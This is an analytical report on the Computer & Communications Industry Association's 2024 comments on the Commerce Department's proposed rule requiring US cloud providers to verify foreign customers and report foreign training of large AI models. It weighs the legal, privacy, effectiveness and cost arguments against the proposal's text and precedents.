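# CCIA's 2024 comments on the Commerce Department's proposed customer-identification rule for cloud providers

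## What Commerce proposed in January 2024 and how the proposal came about

On April 29, 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, filed comments with the US Department of Commerce on a proposed rule for cloud computing. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train certain large AI models. CCIA (2024) urged Commerce to rely mainly on providers' programs for detecting and stopping abuse of their services, rather than on identity checks.

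On the same day, CCIA and ten other associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote jointly to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Their *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (CCIA, 2024) also asked Commerce to move the AI provisions into a separate rule, which CCIA did not request in its own comments.

CCIA, founded in 1972, has its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It describes its work as policy advocacy, litigation and economic research. In its filing, CCIA told Commerce that its members include major US providers of cloud infrastructure, so the rule would have applied directly to some of them, but it did not name them. A footnote on the members' standing in cloud security refers to Google Cloud, and CCIA and NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), from a July 2024 lawsuit over a Texas social media law, lists Google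 among the two groups' members. CCIA's *Complaint* (2025), in a later suit over app stores, lists Google, Apple and Amazon. Cloudflare, which sells content delivery and security services, also lists CCIA among its trade associations. It is therefore fairly certain that Google was a member at the time of the filing. Amazon and Cloudflare probably were too, but this is less certain because the later complaint dates from October 2025 and Cloudflare's list is undated.

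### The problem and the two executive orders

Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) is the most basic layer of cloud computing. A customer rents processing power, storage or network capacity and runs whatever software it chooses, while the provider owns and maintains the hardware. This flexibility is useful to start-ups and hospitals, but also to people who want to use a rented server to break into other people's networks.

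*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a January 29 notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described foreign attackers who rent American servers to steal data, spy, or target critical infrastructure, then move quickly to replacement servers. Some rent through foreign resellers, who buy US cloud capacity and sell it to others. A reseller that keeps no identity records has little to give investigators who make a legal demand. Commerce added that these practices make it harder to find victims and help them defend their networks. It also raised a newer concern, that foreign attackers could rent enough computing power to train AI models that would assist or automate their attacks.

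The older problem had already led President Trump to sign Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, as BSA (2024), a software industry group, recalled in its comments on the rule. In section 1, he directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders, and allowed the Secretary to exempt providers that follow good security practices. Section 2 covered "special measures", or restrictions on particular countries or persons. He issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute under which a president regulates transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

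Commerce began with an advance notice on September 24, 2021, which asked for views before it drafted a rule, and received 21 comments. According to Commerce's summary, commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some predicted that savvy attackers would evade any check, and most worried about cost. Many hoped for an exemption that would let providers avoid the compliance costs by adopting best practices, while some wanted no exemptions. The comments influenced the 2024 proposal, in which Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, left foreign subsidiaries of US providers outside the definition of a US provider, and let each provider fit its procedures to its own risks.

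The next step came more than two years later, on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Trump later revoked. In section 4.2(c), Biden directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person uses a US provider to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, and to make providers cut off foreign resellers that fail to pass on such reports. Section 4.2(d) extended identity verification to the resellers' own foreign customers. The January 2024 proposal combined this order with Executive Order 13984 in a new subpart D of 15 CFR Part 7, which covers the security of technology supply chains. In its filing, CCIA treated the rule as an outgrowth of Executive Order 13984 and Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on federal cybersecurity, and never mentioned Executive Order 14110 by number.

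### Who and what the rule covered

The proposed duties would apply to any "United States person" that offers IaaS, including American companies that only resell another firm's capacity. They would cover a US company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries.

Commerce proposed to cover a broad range of services, including free trials. The rule would apply both to virtual servers, which share one physical machine among several customers, and to dedicated machines rented to a single customer. In its commentary on the definition, Commerce added content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors; proxy services, which relay traffic on a user's behalf; and domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into a numerical address. It excluded only domain name registration. This reading fits poorly with the definition itself, which requires that the customer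 be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined", because someone who uses a domain name resolver ordinarily runs no software on it.

### The Customer Identification Program

The proposal's main requirement was a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written procedure for establishing who a provider's customers are. Every US provider would have had to keep one and make sure that each of its foreign resellers did too. Banks have long had similar "know your customer" (KYC) duties.

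Before opening an account, a provider would first have to determine whether the prospective customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the remaining duties would not apply, although the provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check a customer's claim to be a US person. One of CCIA's main complaints was the amount of data providers would need from Americans to make this determination.

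For a foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have had to obtain at least:

- a full legal or business name;
- an address and the locations from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the place of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number or a virtual currency wallet;
- an email address and telephone contact details;
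- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

Most of this is information that an online shop asks for at checkout. The last item goes further because it requires an ongoing log of the customer's visits.

The proposed rule would have required providers to verify customers' details as well as collect them. A provider could use documents, other methods, or both, as long as its procedures let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. Commerce did not prescribe a particular document or database, but each provider would have had to decide in advance what to do when a check failed: when to refuse an account, what limited use to allow while checks continued, when to close the account, and how to help a legitimate customer who could not pass. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners,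 and providers would have had to recheck customer information periodically.

Providers would have had to keep the resulting records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. The records would have included the identifying details, a copy or description of any document relied on, and an explanation of how the provider resolved discrepancies. Commerce chose two years so that law enforcement could still find the information if suspicion arose after the customer had left. Providers would also have had to protect the records from outsiders and from employees who didn't need to see them.

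The proposed rule would have required each provider to certify its customer identification program (CIP) to Commerce at the start and then every year. The first certification would have included the provider's number of IaaS customers, a list of its foreign resellers, the tools it used to detect malicious activity, and the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity was unverified. For each of those accounts, the provider would have had to give a timeline for verification and a date for closing the account if verification failed. A new provider would have had to certify before serving its first foreign customer. Commerce could have required any provider to supply a copy of its CIP within ten calendar days, assessed its compliance and requested an audit.

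Many resellers are beyond the reach of US regulators, so Commerce proposed making their American suppliers responsible. A provider that received evidence that a foreign reseller had no working CIP, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. Commerce expected to give the industry a year to comply after publication of a final rule.

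### Special measures and penalties

The CIP would have applied to ordinary foreign customers everywhere, while special measures would have targeted known sources of malicious activity. The Secretary could have prohibited or set conditions on accounts for persons in a foreign jurisdiction with a significant number of people who use US cloud services for malicious activity, or who resell services used that way. The Secretary could also have acted against an individual foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct.

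Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consult other departments and weigh the competitive harm to US providers and the effect on legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce published an extension. The notice is inconsistent about when a measure would become binding. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the proposed regulatory text no provider would have to act until at least 180 days after publication.

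Executive Order 13984 contained no penalties, so Commerce turned to those in IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Violations included failing to maintain a CIP, failing to file a required report, and continuing to deal with a reseller that had no CIP.

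### The way out: an abuse deterrence program

Providers could avoid much of this under § 7.306. A provider that set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) could ask the Secretary to find that it follows security best practices, and that finding would exempt it from the CIP. CCIA wanted the proposal to lead with this part.

An ADP focuses more on account activity than on the customer's identity. The provider identifies "Red Flags", patterns or activities that suggest possible malicious use, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account behavior, or a warning from a victim or the police. It then sets up ways to detect and respond to them. It might monitor the account more closely, call the customer, suspend the account, report to law enforcement, or decide that no response is needed. The provider must also update the program as attackers change their methods, train its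 staff, supervise its resellers, and have the board or a senior manager approve the initial plan.

The Secretary would judge whether the program suited the provider's size and products and whether it could deal robustly with Red Flags. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily gave forensic information to law enforcement and whether it had joined a consortium that shares threat data in ways that protect privacy. An exempt provider would still have to send annual updates, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

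The finding would lift the duties to run a CIP (§ 7.302) and certify it (§ 7.304). Section 7.306 is inconsistent on whether the finding would also lift the compliance assessments in § 7.305, which one paragraph includes and another omits. If a foreign reseller had an adequate CIP, its American supplier would not have to police it. No exemption could lift the AI-training reporting requirement or the penalties.

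### The AI-training report

Proposed § 7.308 required a provider to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce took its definition of the word from its export control regulations, where knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Regulators may infer such awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

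A transaction is covered if a foreign person makes it, or someone else makes it for that person, and it leads or could lead to the training of a covered model. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company, pays part of the investment in credits for the American company's computing infrastructure, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. The American company must report the transaction even though no one has rented a server in the usual sense and training has not begun.

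Under the proposal, a provider would have to report the transaction to Commerce within 15 calendar days after it occurred or the provider learned of it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If Commerce asked follow-up questions, the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

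The first half of the report identifies the foreign customer, with much the same details on address, payment and IP addresses that a CIP collects. Even a provider with an exemption would therefore have needed these details for any foreign customer that trained a covered model. The second half describes the training run: the estimated number of computational operations, the expected start and finish dates, and training practices, including the type of AI chip used. The provider would also have had to describe how the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, would be stored and protected, and to disclose security incidents from the previous four years that had led to unauthorized access to weights or source code. Much of this is information about the customer's business that a company renting out servers would not normally have.

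Commerce left open which models would trigger the report. It defined them as models that could aid or automate cyberattacks and that had either the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" (a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious security risks) or other "technical parameters of concern". Commerce would set the specific conditions later, in interpretive rules that it would publish and revise as the technology changed. It suggested that the conditions might include a threshold for the computing power used in training, but gave no figure. CCIA and the other commenters therefore had to respond without knowing how many of their customers' models the reporting duty would cover.

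## CCIA's objections on legal authority and privacy

CCIA argued that the proposed rule would exceed Commerce's legal authority in two ways. First, IEEPA, the emergency statute behind the rule, covers dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, but the rule would also have reached dealings between Americans. Second, Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate the flow of information across borders, but the rule covered services whose business is carrying that information. A court that accepted either argument could have struck down at least part of the rule.

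### Accounts held by Americans

IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". In a legal opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice described the statute's core as the power over commercial transactions in which foreign nationals have an interest. That description covers a German company's account with an American cloud provider but not an Ohio bakery's account with the same provider.

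CCIA argued that the proposed rule would force cloud providers to collect Americans' details as well as foreigners', and to keep them in case of an audit. A provider that failed to identify a foreign customer would risk penalties, but it could not know who was foreign until it had checked everyone.

Commerce's text supports much of this. The preamble says that providers would not have to verify the identity of American customers, but also that every CIP must include the minimum data collection for all prospective customers. The proposed regulation is narrower on collection, because § 7.302(d)(1) requires the listed details only for foreign customers and foreign owners. Providers could choose what to ask everyone else, but they would still have to ask for something, because their due diligence had to establish the customer's "true identity". Under § 7.302(d)(2)(iv), an account is exempt from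 the rest of the rule once the provider "verifies", through documents or other methods, that the customer and all the owners are US persons. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble's assurance that providers would not have to verify Americans' identities.

CCIA's objection about retention is weaker. Commerce tied the two-year record-keeping duty to foreign customers. A provider facing a possible audit would still want proof of how it had decided that a customer was American, and Commerce seems to have foreseen this, since it asked whether to require secure deletion of data on wholly American accounts. CCIA was right that Americans would have had to identify themselves, but it overstated the rule's reach when it claimed that providers would have to "comply with all the requirements" even for purely American transactions.

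It is harder to say whether asking the bakery a question amounts to regulating a domestic transaction. Commerce could have pointed to the word "investigate" in IEEPA and argued that it cannot regulate foreigners' accounts without a way of finding them. Companies already screen American customers along with foreign ones to avoid dealing with people under IEEPA sanctions. But the Treasury generally lets companies decide how to screen, whereas Commerce would have written the duty to check Americans into the regulation. CCIA's argument seems serious but far from certain to win.

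The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, which represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, made the same argument and proposed a solution. For services sold to larger businesses, a provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US IP address, had a US billing address, or certified that it was a US person. Mass-market services would be exempt from the CIP. This would remove most of the burden on Americans, but an attacker could pass the test by renting a US IP address or giving false information.

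To support the limit to foreign property, CCIA cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 case that arose from the Iran hostage crisis. President Carter had nullified court orders that American creditors had obtained against frozen Iranian assets, and ordered the assets' transfer. President Reagan then suspended Americans' pending lawsuits against Iran. The U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized Carter's actions but not Reagan's suspension of the lawsuits, which the Court upheld on other grounds. It reasoned that a lawsuit is an effort to establish liability and determine damages, and is not in itself a transaction involving Iranian property.

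CCIA presented that passage as a rule about which transactions IEEPA covers, although the Court was describing lawsuits, and CCIA left the word "transactions" out of its quotation. CCIA's underlying point still holds, because IEEPA does require a foreign interest in property. But the Court also quoted with approval a lower court's description of the statute's language as "sweeping and unqualified", and it had no reason to consider whether the government may make a business find out which of its customers are foreign.

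### The exception for informational materials

Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exception in 1988, after the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Congress widened it in 1994 to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission", as a federal court in Pennsylvania recounted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). CCIA argued that Commerce would indirectly regulate information by applying the rule to content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. CCIA did not explain how an identity check would do so, but i2Coalition argued that checks on foreigners make it more expensive to serve them, which burdens the information those services carry.

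The main precedents come from President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020. Commerce prohibited American companies from supporting the app in five ways, including distributing it in app stores, hosting it and providing content delivery services. The government argued that these measures covered dealings between businesses and did not restrict users' videos. In September 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* and blocked the app-store ban. It found that the purpose and effect of the measures was to reduce the number of American users to zero. CCIA is therefore right that a rule about infrastructure can violate the exception.

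The reasoning in the court's second opinion is less helpful to CCIA. On December 7, 2020, when it blocked the remaining bans, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia distinguished indirect regulation from an incidental burden. A measure indirectly regulates information if one of its goals is to control information, even if it does so by restricting something else, such as a hosting contract. If it affects information only as a side effect, the burden is incidental and lawful. The court identified the goals from what the government had written when it made the decision. In the TikTok case, the government had named two goals, stopping Americans' data from reaching China and stopping Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans.

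The court took this approach from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeal by a businessman who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The appeals court upheld the travel restrictions even though they made his trade much harder, because the government aimed to deprive Cuba of hard currency and to make a political statement. The appeals court also gave an example of an unlawful indirect rule: allowing the import of posters but requiring the buyer to pay into a blocked bank account.

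Commerce's stated purposes in 2024 were to help law enforcement obtain records, prevent malicious cyber activity and protect national security. None of these concerns what a customer publishes, so under the December test the burden of an identity check looks incidental. *Marland*, a suit by TikTok users, helps CCIA more because the Pennsylvania court considered the measure's effect. But the court excluded "tangential" effects, and the ban it reviewed would have cut off more than 100 million Americans, whereas a foreign publisher who had to show identification could still publish.

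CCIA argued against the identity checks, but its argument would have been stronger against the special measures. If the Secretary had used those measures to bar everyone in a foreign country from American cloud accounts, newspapers and bloggers there would have lost their American hosting along with the hackers.

These precedents are also weak because both courts granted only preliminary injunctions, which required the plaintiffs to show that they were likely to win, and President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021 before any appeals court had ruled. A California court blocked a parallel ban on the messaging app WeChat in September 2020, but on First Amendment grounds, so the decision does little to define the exception. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) interprets the District of Columbia ruling broadly, as covering ordinary user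 data, and concludes that it puts IEEPA limits on the data trade in doubt. That interpretation would strengthen CCIA's argument, but CCIA would still have to show that identity checks regulate the data rather than just make it more expensive to handle.

### The 2026 tariff ruling and other legal objections

On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The decision has little direct bearing on either of CCIA's arguments, because the Court distinguished regulating imports from taxing them, and an identity check is not a tax. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, investigating transactions is one of nine actions that IEEPA lists as open to a president, which if anything helps Commerce. The ruling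 suggests that the justices will hold the government to the statute's wording, and a company challenging the checks on Americans would have cited it.

Other commenters raised legal problems that CCIA did not. i2Coalition objected that Commerce planned to use an interpretive rule, issued without public comment, to define which AI models would trigger a report. Courts allow an agency to skip public comment when it explains an existing rule, but not when it adds a new duty. The objection looks strong because a threshold for computing power would be hard to derive from a phrase like "technical parameters of concern", although Commerce might have relied on an exception for foreign affairs.

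The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) argued that the rule conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may tell the government about customers. It also argued that logging customers' IP addresses would amount to using a "pen register" (a device that records who communicates with whom), which is illegal without a court order. But the pen-register statute makes exceptions when customers consent and when providers are protecting their services from abuse. A provider could probably rely on one of these exceptions, and SIIA did not discuss either.

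In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, also claimed that the rule would violate the Fourth Amendment and due process by requiring providers to notify law enforcement about customers without a court order. But the sections it had in mind let providers choose whether to report customers to the police and cooperate with investigators. A provider that wants the exemption still has a reason to report and cooperate more than it otherwise would.

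### Privacy

CCIA's privacy objections, like its first legal argument, rest on the fact that providers would have to ask everyone for information. It warned that this would create large stores of personal data and that rigid requirements would hinder more private ways of handling it. The Consumer Choice Center added that thousands of providers holding such records would attract hackers.

Commerce had anticipated some of these privacy concerns. It had dropped national identification numbers as burdensome and unnecessary, suggested encryption to enforce the limits on access, and asked whether companies had privacy-enhancing ways to verify the same information. These measures would make a breach less likely and somewhat less damaging, but they do not address the complaint that providers would hold more data. It is unclear how much more they would hold. Commerce believed that many providers already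 collected the listed details, though commenters in 2021 had told it that providers normally required only email addresses and payment methods.

CCIA also predicted conflicts with other privacy laws. It counted sixteen states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws and noted that such laws often restrict the collection and storage of personal information. But it did not name any provision of these laws that the rule would have forced a company to break. State privacy laws commonly allow companies to do what federal law requires, and California's and Virginia's say so expressly. The state laws would have complicated compliance with the rule, but a direct conflict seems unlikely.

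The European objection is stronger. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimization. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce replied that it had sought consistency with international obligations, "either because the specific information requested is not protected", or because the collection fell under an exemption. The first reason is wrong for individual customers, since the GDPR protects their names and email addresses. Commerce did not say which exemption it meant. The most obvious one, processing to meet a legal obligation, covers only obligations under the law of the EU or a member state. Providers might have justified the checks as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, but they would have had to defend that to European regulators themselves.

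CCIA also pointed to an apparent conflict between the rule and a March 2024 Justice Department proposal to keep large quantities of Americans' sensitive personal data away from "countries of concern", such as China and Russia. CCIA argued that customer records collected for a customer identification program (CIP) could count as sensitive data under that proposal, so Commerce would be creating the kind of collection that the Justice Department wanted to protect.

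The Justice Department published its final rule in January 2025, and most of it took effect that April. The rule only partly supports CCIA's claim. A customer's name linked to an IP address can count as sensitive data when a company holds enough such records. But the rule restricts transactions that give countries of concern, or people tied to them, access to the data. It does not stop an American company from collecting information about its own customers, so a provider could have obeyed both rules. The Justice Department even requires companies to verify their vendors' identities for some transactions. CCIA's point remains as a practical worry that a larger store of data gives foreign spies more to steal. The Justice Department also based its rule on IEEPA, and it limited "informational materials" to expressive material, a much narrower reading than the one CCIA urged on Commerce.

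CCIA's last privacy objection concerned people outside the United States. Foreign resellers would have had to collect their customers' details even when the servers were abroad, and some governments could then demand the records. CCIA also feared that other governments would copy the rule and use it against dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. Commerce's safeguards offer little protection against demands for records, because they allow third parties "lawful" access and a reseller's own government can usually make its demands lawful. The fear of imitation is harder to assess. India ordered cloud and virtual private network providers to record customers' names, addresses and IP addresses in April 2022, nearly two years before Commerce's proposal, so governments don't need an American example to adopt such rules, although one would make it harder for the United States to object.

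## CCIA's objections on effectiveness, cost and the exemption

CCIA also argued that the CIP would not work because foreign attackers would get around the identity checks, and that the checks would use up money providers could spend on better defenses. It wanted Commerce to rely mainly on abuse deterrence programs (ADPs) instead.

### Whether identity checks would stop attackers

CCIA named stolen identities, stolen customer logins and "IP spoofing" as three ways around the checks. A careful check might catch someone opening an account with a stolen identity. But a stolen login gives access to an existing account, so no check at sign-up can catch it. In the narrow sense, IP spoofing means forging the return address on internet traffic, which wouldn't help anyone open an account because the provider's replies would go to the forged address. CCIA probably meant connecting through a hacked American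 computer or a virtual private network, which is easy to do.

An American address would be especially useful to attackers under this rule, because an attacker who passed for an American would escape the rest of the CIP. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, predicted in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers would recruit American straw customers or invent American personas. It expected the checks to be "a mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors".

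CCIA's one real-world example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. According to the Reuters article that CCIA cited, the group took control of vulnerable routers, modems and security cameras around the world and hid later attacks behind them. A group with its own network of hijacked devices has less need to rent a server, and a CIP would do nothing about the devices. The example supports the claim that skilled attackers have an alternative if renting becomes harder, but it doesn't show that identity checks fail against attackers who do rent servers.

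There is little evidence on how attackers get cloud accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts, which supports CCIA's argument. There is also evidence from finance that sign-up checks are getting easier to beat. American Banker's *White House lays out plan to crack down on illicit crypto* quotes Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, as saying that some services now use AI to bypass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Neither source gives the share of attackers who steal accounts, invent identities, or sign up with a reseller that doesn't check identities. CCIA's argument depends heavily on those shares, because a sign-up check is useless against attackers who steal accounts but could be quite effective against those who use such resellers.

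### What the NSTAC report found

CCIA relied most on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). In December 2022 the Executive Office of the President had asked the committee to study how foreign attackers abuse American internet infrastructure and to look for improvements within a "voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", so the assignment already favored alternatives to regulation.

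Executives from Amazon and the chipmaker Broadcom led the subcommittee that prepared the report. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) lists the subcommittee's members, who included employees of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare and two officials from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The full committee approved the report unanimously on September 26, 2023. A Microsoft executive chaired the meeting, and all 22 committee members present were from companies, according to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). Several of these companies sell the cloud services that the rule would have covered, and Google was almost certainly a CCIA member, so the report is not independent support for CCIA's position.

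The subcommittee based its view of KYC on briefings from officials, companies and outside experts, who disagreed about its value. Some government officials thought KYC would standardize data collection and make threats easier to monitor. Another official had no data on whether it would be useful, and pointed out that attackers often change their methods in response to new rules. Company representatives doubted that KYC would prevent abuse or help investigators after an attack. Some briefers thought cloud providers could adopt banks' approach to KYC, but some people from the financial sector thought KYC was of limited use even there. Others pointed out that customers open cloud accounts much faster than bank accounts. The committee could not find any study comparing the two industries.

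NSTAC concluded in its working draft that the KYC requirement in Executive Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The subcommittee's co-chair was more cautious when he presented the report. According to the minutes, he said KYC requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse, which leaves open whether they could do so alongside other measures.

NSTAC recommended that government and industry write best practices together. Commerce could then give providers that followed them an exemption from identity checks. NSTAC wanted this done before Commerce required any data collection. When Commerce published its proposal four months later, it was still asking the public whether suitable best practices existed.

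CCIA was right that an approach centered on ADPs would fit NSTAC's recommendations, but it was less careful with the evidence behind them. It quoted NSTAC as cautioning that KYC rules could expand the market for stolen identities, but that warning appears in NSTAC's report as part of a summary of what briefers had said. CCIA also left out the officials who favored KYC and NSTAC's admission that the scale of the abuse "is not well understood or documented".

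Some of NSTAC's criticism was also out of date by April 2024. NSTAC had assessed a plan to collect national identification numbers, which Commerce later dropped. Its briefers had complained that KYC would miss the customers of foreign resellers, but the proposed rule covered them. The objection that attackers can pose as Americans still applied in full.

### Records for investigators

CCIA judged the CIP by whether it would deter attackers, but deterrence was only part of its purpose. In § 7.300, the Department of Commerce listed record-keeping first, "in order to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records", and prevention second. Those records can help investigators trace an attacker even if the identity check didn't stop the attack. For example, if someone opened five accounts under false names but paid for them all from the same cryptocurrency wallet, investigators could use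 the wallet to link the accounts even though the names were useless.

It is unclear how much of this information would be new. NSTAC noted that a hosting company may already see an attacker's billing details and where the attacker logged in from. For such companies, the rule would mainly add verification and a fixed retention period for the records. It would probably change more at resellers that keep no such records. Foreign resellers make up a tiny percentage of cloud sales, according to NSTAC, but they could account for a larger share of the abuse.

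The rule's exemption for Americans would weaken this benefit too. If an attacker posed as an American or took over an American's account, the provider would have only the records it chose to keep.

NSTAC's briefers also worried that attackers would move to uncooperative providers abroad, where American police cannot easily demand records. Such a move would hurt the police but might help intelligence agencies that focus on foreign targets. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that attackers use rented American servers partly because their traffic then looks domestic, which helps them avoid government surveillance, and attackers who moved abroad would lose some of that cover.

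CCIA's argument is convincing as applied to state hackers, who have the money and skill to get around the checks. It is weaker for ordinary criminals, especially those who rent cloud services through careless resellers. CCIA did not discuss whether the customer-identification records would help investigators.

### What the checks would cost

CCIA called the compliance costs "substantial" but gave no figures. Commerce estimated them at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

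Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, Commerce counted about 25 core cloud providers and assumed that a fifth of them had already done the necessary work, which left 20. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

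Commerce then assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year subject to the rule, and that an operations manager would spend about 20 minutes checking each one. At $118 an hour, the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead, each check would cost about $39.

| Yearly cost to the whole industry | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
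| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on foreign resellers and customers | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The table spreads one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. Commerce also calculated the costs at 3 percent, which produced the slightly lower minimum of $270,672.

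The low estimate is hard to believe. It implies that the country's main cloud providers would together open only 2,000 covered accounts a year and would spend more on updating their written procedures than on checking customers. The high estimate includes far more companies, but nearly all of the added ones are small, and it still includes only 1,000 accounts for each of the largest providers. Commerce itself believed that four large companies dominate the market.

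If a single hypothetical provider opened one million covered accounts in a year, the checks would cost it about $39 million at Commerce's rate, 500 times the low estimate for the entire industry's checks. They would also take about 165 full-time employees. No provider has published such an account total, and one that large would surely automate most of the work. If automation cut the cost to $1 an account, the bill would fall to $1 million.

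Commerce also left several costs out of its estimate. It counted the time of managers and lawyers, but not software, secure storage or outside verification services. It counted only new accounts, although providers would have had to set a timeline for verifying existing foreign customers too. It did not estimate the value of lost business, and it said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. CCIA could have used any of these gaps to argue that Commerce had not shown the rule was worth its cost, but it didn't discuss the estimate.

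CCIA argued that providers would have to pay for the checks out of money they now spend on security. By Commerce's figures, a provider with 100 new covered accounts a year and no foreign resellers would pay about $11,200 to get started and $10,500 a year after that. Those sums could hurt a small hosting company but would hardly matter to one the size of Google, so CCIA's argument is more plausible for small providers than for large ones.

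Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the real burden would be much greater because providers would need entirely new compliance teams, as banks have. The Chamber gave no figures either. It suggested lighter duties for smaller companies if Commerce insisted on a CIP. Commerce had already rejected a complete exemption for small companies, arguing that attackers could exploit any unregulated provider.

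### Free security services

CCIA predicted that the costs would force providers to stop offering many free or cheap security services. It mentioned protection against denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and certificates that let websites encrypt their visitors' connections. Small businesses and civil society groups rely on these services, so losing them would make the internet less secure.

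This argument is plausible because a $39 check is hard to justify for a customer who pays nothing, and the proposed definition did include free products. But it is uncertain whether the definition covered these services. It required that customers be able to run software on the product, which they can't do with a certificate. However, Commerce had counted content delivery networks as covered, and providers often use those to filter out attacks, so attack filtering may have been covered too.

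Commerce could have solved the problem fairly easily by stating that the definition excluded free security services. It could also have used § 7.306, which allowed the Secretary to exempt "any specific type of Account". CCIA did not ask for either change, and it gave no example of a provider that planned to end a free service.

### Putting abuse programs first

The best argument for relying mainly on ADPs, as CCIA wanted, is that they cover cases that identity checks miss. A provider that monitors how customers use their accounts may notice a hijacked account or an attacker posing as an American.

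The two approaches also overlap more than CCIA suggested. NSTAC reported that some companies already collect names, addresses and phone numbers at sign-up, and may refuse an account if the mailing address doesn't match the location of the customer's IP address. Others limit how much computing power a new customer can use, or score customers with software trained on past fraud. Under an ADP, providers would still check identities but would have more freedom to decide which customers to check and how closely.

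The evidence for ADPs is no better than the evidence for KYC, however. NSTAC learned about these practices largely from the companies that use them, and it did not measure how much abuse they prevent. An ADP also would not guarantee investigators the records that a CIP would. Commerce could have dealt with this by requiring exempt providers to keep basic customer records, but CCIA did not propose that.

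CCIA's criticism of the exemption process is stronger. It said that Commerce had set no deadline for decisions and had given little guidance on how to apply. Commerce could also revoke an exemption at any time, and CCIA found no provision for notice or an appeal. It also objected that providers would get no grace period if their applications failed. CCIA predicted that many companies would therefore choose a CIP, even if they thought an ADP would work better.

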